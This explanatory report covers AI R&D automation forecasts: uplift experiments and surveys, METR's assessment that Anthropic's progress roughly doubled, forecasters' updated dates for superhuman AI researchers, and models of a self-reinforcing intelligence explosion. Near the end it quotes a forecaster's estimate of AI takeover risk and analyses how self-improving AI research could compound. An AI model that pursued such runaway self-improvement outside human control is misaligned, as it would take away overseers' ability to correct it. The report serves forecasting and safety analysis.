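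In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa pointed out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing the acceleration parameter alone could move the Automated Coder (AC) milestone from 2028 to 2049. His own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons. To be cautious, he also ruled out acceleration in the horizon trend and complete automation. The model's median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on it and doesn't put much weight on the exact date, but his result shows that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't depend on a curve that rises to infinity.

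### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has based its forecast on three trends. Each forecaster decides how to weight them.

| Anchor | The trend | What the forecaster has to guess | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Length of coding tasks that AI completes | The horizon an AC needs | Shape of the curve and the threshold are both uncertain |
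| Coding uplift | How much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies | The uplift at which AI could replace them | Today's uplift is hard to measure |
| Revenue | Yearly income of the leading AI developer | The income such a company would have when it reaches an AC | Income also depends on profit margins and on how many chips serve customers |

The revenue anchor assumes that revenue rises with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, or about a year's progress. The forecasters expect growth to slow, with a central estimate of five to seven times a year. At sixfold annual growth, requiring ten times as much revenue delays the forecast AC date by about 15 months. Companies publish or leak their revenue, so this trend is easy to follow, but of the anchors it is the least directly related to programming.

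Kokotajlo already preferred uplift in December 2025, when he called it a much better trend to extrapolate "if only we had the data". Its great advantage is that the level at which AI could replace programmers is clearer. For time horizons, the range he had mentioned runs from a month to a hundred years, or about ten doublings. For uplift, he estimates 20x and the full AI Futures Model gives 32x, a difference of less than one doubling. Lifland and colleagues expect some acceleration in uplift too, but the forecast depends on it much less.

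### The simple uplift model

Lifland and colleagues also offer a version with only three inputs, which assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1x means AI gives no help.

Kwa's model helps to explain why this is a sensible quantity to extend. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Then

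uplift = 1 / (1 − f), so uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f)

An uplift of 2x means that AI does half of the work, and 20x means that it does 95%. Kwa assumes that this share, f, follows a logistic curve as effective compute grows. Uplift minus one equals f / (1 − f), which grows exponentially on such a curve as long as effective compute grows at a steady rate.

Kokotajlo's inputs in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an AC at 20x. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The AC then arrives in May 2028. Changing the inputs gives these dates:

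| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 months | February 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

Lowering today's uplift to 1.2x delays the AC by a year, while shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months brings it forward by six months. Changing the threshold has little effect. A large error in the doubling time would shift the date even more than the change in uplift does, because the wait is directly proportional to the doubling time.

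### How much AI speeds up programmers now

METR ran the best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them faster, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

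An uplift below 1x doesn't fit the simple model, because uplift minus one is then negative, and doubling a negative number never leads to 20x. The model can only start from the point where AI begins to help.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers now finished tasks 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, although the uncertainty range for each group included no speedup. These figures probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more of the keenest AI users from taking part.

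Surveys give much higher numbers. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two figures differ partly because people use AI for things they would otherwise not bother with. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days without AI, but the dashboard hardly helps the project. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains of any group.

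| Evidence | Date | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR experiment, 16 developers | February–June 2025 | 0.84x |
| METR experiment, new developers | From August 2025 | 1.04x |
| METR experiment, returning developers | From August 2025 | 1.22x |
| METR survey, value of work | February–April 2026 | 1.4x to 2x |
| METR survey, speed | February–April 2026 | 3x |
| Anthropic staff survey | April 2026 | 4x |

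The experiments have the better method, but they used older AI and open-source developers, while the AC is defined by what happens at a leading AI company. Anthropic's survey covers staff at such a company but relies on their impressions, and METR suspects that they, too, count time saved on tasks they would never have done without AI. Kokotajlo's 2x falls between the experimental and survey results, and is close to Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole.

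Records of actual work don't narrow the range much. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven METR staff worked 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they used Claude Code for. This is a loose upper limit on their overall speedup, since it leaves out the work they did without Claude Code.

A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (late November 2026), gave every participant AI, which avoids the problem of developers who refuse to work without it. Participants tried to make a training script run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 1.2x over working without AI on that task, Fable 5's would be about 2.2x. However, the task suits AI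 unusually well because it is easy to check whether a script runs faster.

Faster coding may also not increase the output of finished software by as much. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and found that AI agents raised coding productivity, but output rose by less because colleagues took longer to review the code and more of it needed revision. If review was 10% of the original work and never got faster, uplift could not exceed 10x, even if coding were instant. A company could then dismiss its programmers only after AI took over the reviewing too.

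### How fast uplift is growing

Kokotajlo's doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore doubled 3.6 times, or once every two months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was ahead of the company's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

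Lifland and colleagues argue that the staff's bias matters little here unless it grew over time. That is true if respondents exaggerate the gain (uplift minus one) by a constant factor, but less certain if the kind of person who answers has changed. According to METR, Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, while the Mythos survey had 130.

METR's own survey points to slower growth. Its respondents put the value of their work at 1.3 times the no-AI level in March 2025 and twice that level in March 2026, which implies that the gain from AI doubled about every seven months. They expected 2.5 times by March 2027, which implies a doubling time of more than 20 months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the shorter doubling time gives an AC date of January 2029 and the longer one gives late 2033. Kwa's assumptions about computing power, algorithms and automation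 imply a doubling time of five to 14 months at the start of 2026, so Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is at the fast end.

Varying today's uplift across its plausible range moves the forecast date by a year or two, while varying its growth rate moves the date by about six years. The doubling time is therefore the most important thing to measure.

### How the medians moved

Before its November 2026 revision, the AI Futures Project published these medians for the AC:

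| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The forecasts changed in April because of new evidence. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had assumed, so Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon an AC would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier. The group also cited the commercial success of coding agents. By early February, nine months after its release, Claude Code had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion.

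In August, the change came mostly from the method. Kokotajlo's inputs gave nearly the same date under all three anchors, which made him slightly more confident. He then moved his median one month earlier because events were running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. His median is six months earlier than the simple uplift model's date, partly because uplift speeds up in the full model as AI gets close to doing all the coding.

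The agreement between the three anchors is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all of them and the forecasters admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

Lifland distrusts the model more. In 2025 he forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, although his model's estimate was December 2028, and he now thinks his instinct was better than the model. He still adds time for unknown mistakes and for a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029. He thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%. One of his worries is that AI's judgement and trustworthiness may improve more slowly than its technical skill. In that case companies would still need programmers to supervise it.

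Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median about two years earlier between December and August, but the two medians remained just over two years apart. Lifland has admitted that this is somewhat concerning.

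## Is AI already speeding up AI research enough to bring the dates forward?

The forecasts of August 2026 depended heavily on how much AI was speeding up research inside the leading companies, which outsiders could estimate only from surveys and a few experiments. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. Within a week the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward by a year or more.

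### What METR found at Anthropic

The assessment lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the time of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the data covered unreleased models, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

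Most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its growth since October 2025 amounts to about two years of earlier progress in one year, but the estimate depends on which models METR includes and how it analyses them:

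| Measurement | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval: 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. AECI may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the old pace look too slow and the speedup too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

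Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos Preview came out, and otherwise the old pace. The newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x and made that interpretation much harder to defend, but nobody outside the companies that built them can test them.

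Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

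Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private, so exaggeration by the company is not an obvious explanation for the result. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

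Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, use the factor of two in their threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

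### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably mattered when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Human researchers' invention of reasoning models, for example, caused the earlier speedup that Epoch AI found across the industry. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration since late 2025 to AI are redacted.

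In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the 26% figure is doubtful. The increase is more believable, unless the newer models also tended to give higher ratings.

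"Led" is also a strong word for what Claude does. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic writes that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to aim for. METR similarly found in October that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

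The speedup, if it is real, comes from people choosing the experiments and AI running them quickly. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked this possibility. METR (2026) objected in its review that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do the research alone. METR also thought the report relied too much on a small, badly framed staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

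Anthropic's code output gives a rough check on staff opinions. Contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) fed this number into several standard economic models, and all of them gave a speedup of more than 2x for researchers from coding agents alone. He had to assume that a line of code was as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. If AI writes three lines where a person would have written one, much of the eightfold increase comes from longer code.

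### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, estimated how much more.

She starts from effective compute. Because training computation and the gains from better algorithms multiply, their growth rates add. Call the growth rate of training computation c and that of algorithms s. Researchers can speed up only s, so to double the total they must raise it from s to c + 2s. That is an increase by a factor of

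(c + 2s) / s = 2 + c/s

If training computation supplies half of all growth, then c = s and algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast. If it supplies a third, algorithmic progress has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and gives labour and experiments equal weight:

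algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment computation^0.5

If the computing power used for experiments stays on its old trend, research labour has to grow by a factor equal to the square of the desired speedup. Making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

That is enough to start the acceleration but not to sustain it. After a year at double speed, researchers have used up two years' worth of the easier ideas, while staff and chips have had only one year to grow. AI's contribution must therefore keep growing to make up the difference and hold the pace steady. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10x, which she calls very uncertain.

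A 10x uplift in this sense means that each researcher gets ten days' worth of thinking, reading, talking and coding done every day. This is a stronger claim than saying that each researcher has ten assistants, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved that uplift by hiring any number of people.

The result depends on the formula. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a similar model with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment computation, which lowers the 4-to-9 range to about 3.5 to 7.4. The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing chips. If researchers already get all they can from each experiment, more labour adds little. The required uplift could then be far above 10x, or even impossible, in which case something besides labour must have increased.

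Cotra's main worry is that the acceleration will compound, with better AI speeding up the research that produces the next AI. She writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. An invented example shows how much depends on compounding. Suppose that a milestone is three years away at the old pace:

| Pace of progress | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Old pace | 36 months |
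| Steady 1.4x | 26 months |
| Steady 2x | 18 months |
| 2x now, doubling every year | 12 months |

Even a steady 2x halves the wait. Compounding removes another six months here, and it would remove more if the milestone were further away.

### The November update

Five days after METR published its two estimates, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted them into a single AI-driven acceleration of 1.7x. (Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in the AECI figure gives nearly the same result, 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.) The group estimates that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

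Even with Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the August set, the group's own model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7x by November. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. After the update, all the forecasters thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

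Lifland and colleagues used several separate methods to date the SAR:

| Method | SAR arrives | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No further speedup from automation |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | Accurate self-reports |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how automated its research is | Late 2027 | Accurate ratings of Anthropic's own tasks |
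| Extend the growth in research uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 | An assumption about how much AI helped a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | AI that can keep improving itself through software alone |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs that match 1.7x | February 2027 | A model that thought 1.7x very unlikely |

Most of these dates fall in the second half of 2027, but the methods behind them share much of their evidence. Nearly all of that evidence comes from one company, and much of it from METR's assessment or from that company's own staff and models. If METR overestimated the acceleration, several of the dates would move later.

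The February date is the least convincing. To get it, the forecasters ran their old model many times and kept only the runs that reached 1.7x by November. In most of these, AI was already very capable. In the median case, its research taste in September 2026 matched that of a median human researcher, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training. When the forecasters also required the acceleration to have been only 1.2x in May, the date moved later.

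A surprising measurement can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. If the 4% is correct, and a report like METR's is ten times as likely to appear when AI-driven acceleration is 1.7x or more than when it isn't, the report raises the probability of such acceleration from 4% to 29% (0.04 × 10 / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96)), a big change but far from certainty. Someone who distrusts the AI Futures Model can reasonably ignore the 4%, but should then also ignore the February date, which comes from the same model.

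The estimate that includes all developers leads to a much smaller update. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4x acceleration, it contributed about 1.3x. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x for 2026, so a result of 1.3x would give him little reason to change his dates.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. They looked for reasons their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusions.

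### More chips for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings. Two weeks later, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argued that people had updated too quickly. He noticed that METR had ruled out training computation as the cause but not computation for experiments. Cotra's derivation and Tadepalli's explainer both assume that experiment computation stayed on trend.

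In Greenblatt's model, doubling experiment computation relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly did increase its experiment computation. When researchers can code up ideas faster, each additional chip for testing them becomes more valuable, and he thinks it would be "crazy" for a company not to devote more chips to experiments.

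A follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), puts numbers on this. It assumes that AI makes researchers K times as productive and that the company therefore gives them K times as much computation for experiments. With Greenblatt's weights, labour then gets 55% of the credit and computation 45%. METR's 80% splits into 44% for AI and 36% for computation, with 20% left for other causes. Anthropic staff whom METR interviewed gave Tadepalli's argument some support. One said that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked, and another said that the bottlenecks were now ideas and computation rather than code.

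METR foresaw no significant shortage of computation for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this as a sign that Anthropic can add as much computation as its researchers need, rather than as an objection to his argument.

His calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last, which he admits is probably false. The company has to buy extra chips or take them from training runs or paying customers. If the cost rose steeply, the company would add fewer chips and AI's share of the credit would be larger. He estimates that the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of computation to restore that share to 80%.

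One could fairly reply that this is partly an argument about words. If Anthropic bought more computing power for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the faster researchers nor the extra chips. On that view, AI caused the whole 80%, and Tadepalli has only described how it did so.

The distinction still matters for the forecasts because it changes how capable AI must already be. If labour and experiment computation both rise by a factor of K, algorithmic progress also rises by K, so the speedup in algorithmic progress does not need to be squared to find the increase in labour. The table applies this to different estimates of the overall speedup, using Cotra's equal weights and assuming that training computation supplies between a third and a half of all growth. It leaves out the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find.

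| Overall pace | Labour uplift needed if experiment computation stays on trend | Labour uplift needed if it rises in step |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 2.6x to 3.2x | 1.6x to 1.8x |
| 1.7x | 4.2x to 5.8x | 2.1x to 2.4x |
| 2x | 6.3x to 9x | 2.5x to 3x |
| 3x | 16x to 25x | 4x to 5x |

With more chips for experiments, an initial labour uplift of only 2.5x to 3x could therefore be enough to double the pace of progress. That fits Kwa's "more than 2x" and is much more plausible than 9x. METR could be right about the overall pace even if Cotra's 10x is far too high.

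It would also make an explosion in 2027 less likely, because the company would have to keep adding chips to keep accelerating. Better AI can speed up software work almost at once, but a new data centre takes much longer to build. Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how much its computing power for experiments has grown since October 2025.

### What a sevenfold speedup would imply

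The highest estimates of uplift come from informal Slack polls in which Anthropic staff used emoji to report how much the latest model had sped up their own work. The reported uplift reached 12x in October 2026. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra says they match her 10x estimate "surprisingly well", but her calculation is very uncertain and the polls are informal, so the match doesn't add much confidence to either.

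Tadepalli tested a lower number, a 7x speedup of researchers. In his first explainer, he had found that this would produce an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.6x, close to the AI Futures Project's figure. He later calculated that if researchers really were seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experiment computation, than give up its best AI.

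Both percentages follow from Greenblatt's weights if the value of a research staff grows with the square root of its size, since people who work in parallel get in each other's way. Seven times the speed is then worth 7² = 49 times the staff, so the company could lose 48 of every 49 researchers (98%) and still get the same value from its staff. For chips, the equivalent factor is 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11, so it could lose ten of every eleven (91%). The 7x figure still looks implausible under a milder assumption about teamwork. If value grew with staff to the power of 0.7, Anthropic would still prefer losing 94% of its researchers to losing the speedup.

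A company in that position would be close to having an Automated Coder, and there is still no public sign of one. Tadepalli suspects that most Anthropic researchers would reject the 98% figure if asked.

OpenAI put a similar question to its own researchers. Tadepalli reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computation, or 40% of its staff, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Under the same assumptions the two answers agree well:

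- Giving up 30% of computation implies an uplift of (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.34.
- Giving up 40% of staff implies an uplift of (1/0.6)^0.5 ≈ 1.29.

An uplift of about 1.3x would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%, far less than METR's estimate for Anthropic.

But the researchers compared new AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so their figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. If that help was 1.25x, the starting point in Anthropic's staff surveys, the total is about 1.6x (1.25 × 1.3), still far below 7x. The comparison with GPT-5.2 also fits METR's question fairly well, since METR asked how much progress has sped up since October 2025.

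OpenAI's AI may help its researchers less than Anthropic's does, and people may be reluctant to say they would trade colleagues for software. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be above 1.3x, though not by much. His survey is still better evidence than the Slack polls, because it makes people think about what they would give up. Asking for a multiple encourages large answers, and he would bet that people who report being 12 times as productive would not say they were 1,100% more productive. He wrote his first review of METR's assessment in eight hours with AI's help and thinks it would otherwise have taken a full working week, which is a 5x speedup on that task but not on his work as a whole.

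### Google catches up

If AI-driven research now decided which company was ahead, a company with weaker internal AI should fall further behind. Google DeepMind had seemed to be falling behind, but by November its new Gemini models, Carbon and Neon, had roughly closed the gap in public models. Six months before Tadepalli's article, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was far behind the leading public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 Pro. The chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis had argued that DeepMind was no longer a leading AI company, and Tadepalli had thought the same. Google's published results on research automation also looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's account of Anthropic.

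This is evidence against the idea that AI uplift already matters more than anything else. But, as Tadepalli concedes, Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models that they haven't released, so Google may have caught up only with what its rivals chose to sell. Google could also have used its large supply of chips to make up for slower research. Its recovery would then fit Tadepalli's view that computation still matters a great deal, but would be weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's researchers work.

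The revenue figures also count slightly against a sharp acceleration. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, asked Paul Christiano in November why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Fortune reported that month that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, after about 144% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter is still 4.7-fold growth a year, slightly below the AI Futures Project's central estimate of five to seven times. Revenue is only weak evidence about research, because it depends on prices and on how many chips serve customers, and unreleased models earn nothing.

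### Forecasts after METR's assessment

In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, would arrive within a year if nobody slowed development. He put the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10% than to 1%. His new forecast attracted attention because he runs the Alignment Research Center, used to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and had recently joined OpenAI's board, although he was speaking for himself.

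Christiano's one in three is close to the low end of the AI Futures Project's 35–65%, but his window ends about six weeks earlier, in mid-November 2027. He was also forecasting superintelligence, which is a more demanding standard than TED-AI. His forecast was therefore roughly as aggressive as those of the group's more cautious members, and possibly more so.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, put the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a serious possibility.

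Mowshowitz and Tadepalli both thought people had reacted strangely to METR's assessment. Tadepalli thought they had changed their views too much, while Mowshowitz thought they should have changed them months earlier, since the companies had been describing the acceleration all along. In its document on Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x.

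Tadepalli gave no date for an SAR in his reply. He also thinks the assessment doesn't cover the step from an SAR to a TED-AI, which requires skill in fields where AI researchers have much less data. Someone could therefore accept METR's 2x, expect an SAR in 2027, and still keep the same date for human-level AI.

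## Would automating AI research bring human-level ability in everything else?

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) only has to excel at AI research, while a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) also has to match the best lawyers, doctors and managers. Forecasters who expect a TED-AI soon after an SAR assume that developing the missing abilities is just more AI research. If AI is a poor lawyer because it learns too little from each case, an SAR can look for a better way of learning. Mowshowitz, for example, says that anyone with an SAR can use it to build better AI, and so quickly ends up with a TED-AI.

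In 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated how much automating AI research could speed up progress, in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* of *Situational Awareness*. Better algorithms were then making AI about three times as efficient every year. He argued that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 times as many researchers could make AI 100,000 times as efficient in a single year, which would take ten years at the 2024 rate.

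The argument holds only if automated research keeps speeding up without running short of ideas or chips, and if its results carry over to fields other than AI. Some people accept one of these conditions and doubt the other.

### The feedback loop

Tom Davidson, who works at the research group Forethought, analysed the speeding up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop with three links:

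1. More capable AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour raises the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. More effort produces more capable AI.

His test is whether the loop speeds up when the company adds no chips. Each link's strength is the number of doublings it produces for each doubling of its input. The loop speeds up if the product of the three strengths is more than 1 and slows down if it is less.

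An invented example shows why. Suppose that doubling AI's capability doubles research labour (strength 1), and that doubling all the research effort so far doubles capability twice (strength 2). Each new doubling of capability then takes √2, or 1.41, times as much work as the one before. The outcome depends on the middle link:

- **Strength 0.7.** Twice the labour makes research 1.62 times as fast (2^0.7), so the next doubling takes 1.41 / 1.62 = 87% as long. The three strengths multiply to 1.4.
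- **Strength 0.3.** Twice the labour makes research only 1.23 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 115% as long. The strengths multiply to 0.6.

If the first doubling takes three months in both cases, the times are:

| Doubling of capability | Loop strength 1.4 | Loop strength 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 months | 3 months |
| Fifth | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth | 0.9 months | 10.5 months |
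| All ten together | 17 months | 61 months |

Taken literally, the stronger loop would produce infinitely many doublings within 23 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this kind of growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time for each pass through the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, and each model brought one doubling, the doublings in the example would stop getting shorter at about the ninth, though progress would still be extremely fast.

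### How far Davidson changed his estimates

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led Davidson to raise his estimate of every link, though by different amounts. He now thinks the first link is "much stronger" than he had believed, because capability scores had risen by about two years' worth of earlier progress and he would have expected so much extra labour to require a much larger rise.

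He considers the second link only "slightly stronger". Growth in training computation hadn't sped up, yet progress had. That counts against the most extreme view of chips as a bottleneck, on which extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It doesn't test the milder view that he finds more plausible, in which a shortage of chips limits the speedup to several times today's pace. (In the first version of his article, six days earlier, Davidson had written that the evidence "rules out" the strong view.)

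The third link is "a bit stronger", because part of the earlier speedup came from AI progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. Someone who doubts that AI supplied much of the labour should consider this link stronger still, since something must explain the faster progress. Davidson allows that unusually fast growth in hiring or in computing power for experiments might explain it instead.

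Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments almost certainly increased during Anthropic's acceleration. If he is right, the acceleration didn't test the loop with chips held fixed, and Davidson's changes were probably too large. Even with those changes, Davidson is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be, and writes that "it could still go either way".

Some new algorithms help only when companies train larger models, and this may be the most serious threat to the loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training computation stayed constant, which would halve the strength of the loop. In the example above, 1.4 would become 0.7 and the explosion would not happen. Experts disagree so widely about limits like this one that *the software intelligence explosion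 debate needs experiments* calls for testing them directly.

Automated research could still speed up progress if the loop is below the threshold for an explosion. In his first version, Davidson estimated that automation would make progress two to three times as fast in that case.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is today just to sustain itself.

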